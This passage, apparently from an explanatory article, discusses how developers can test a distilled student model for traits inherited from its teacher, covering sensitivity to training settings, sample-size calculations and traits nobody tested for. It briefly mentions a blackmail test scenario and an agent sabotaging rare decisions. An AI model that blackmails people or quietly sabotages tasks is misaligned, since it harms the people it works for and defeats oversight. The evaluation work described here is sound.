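The developer should test the student they plan to release, trained with the settings they plan to use, because those settings can change whether a trait transfers. Cloud's group had found that preferences for kangaroos and leopards did not transfer in Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues got strong transfer for kangaroos by using the most restrictive LoRA setting and tuning the learning rate, though they still saw no reliable transfer for leopards. For owls and dogs, students trained at the learning rates that gave the best predictions of new number sequences picked up little of the preference. A pilot run with different settings could therefore give a false alarm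 or miss a trait that the final student will pick up.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose a student shows a trait in 3% of its answers and the control student shows it in 1%. With 100 answers from each, the developer should expect about three cases from the student and one from the control. But in about 22% of such tests, the student would show the trait no more often than the control.

The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each student is

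n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 764

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The developer would then expect about 23 cases against 8. For rarer behavior with the same threefold difference, the number grows quickly:

| Student with the trait | Control student | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
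| 3% | 1% | about 760 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | about 7,800 |
| 0.03% | 0.01% | about 78,000 |

These numbers hold only if the answers are independent. Twenty answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so it is better to ask many questions a few times each. Collecting more answers from one model also can't show how much a second training run would differ. That takes repeated training runs, like those in the open-model blackmail experiment.

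A student that gives n answers without showing a trait could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 answers, that is 0.3%. Such a rate hardly matters for a fondness for cats, but an agent that makes 100,000 decisions a day could sabotage 300 of them. Scenarios built to tempt the model, like the blackmail test, make rare behavior more common and so easier to detect, but the developer can't infer from the rate in such a scenario how often the behavior will occur in ordinary use.

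### Traits nobody thought to test

A confusion matrix covers only the traits the developer has named, so a clean result for ten traits is no evidence about an eleventh. Larger samples don't help if none of the questions brings the trait out. Attribution can show that a student has absorbed a teacher's writing habits, but not which dispositions it also picked up.

A developer has some chance of noticing an unexpected trait by reading the student's open-ended answers, especially alongside a control student's answers to the same prompts. Testing the teacher broadly before distillation also helps, because the developer can then check the student for each fault found in the teacher. Neither method is likely to reveal a trait that appears only in rare situations.
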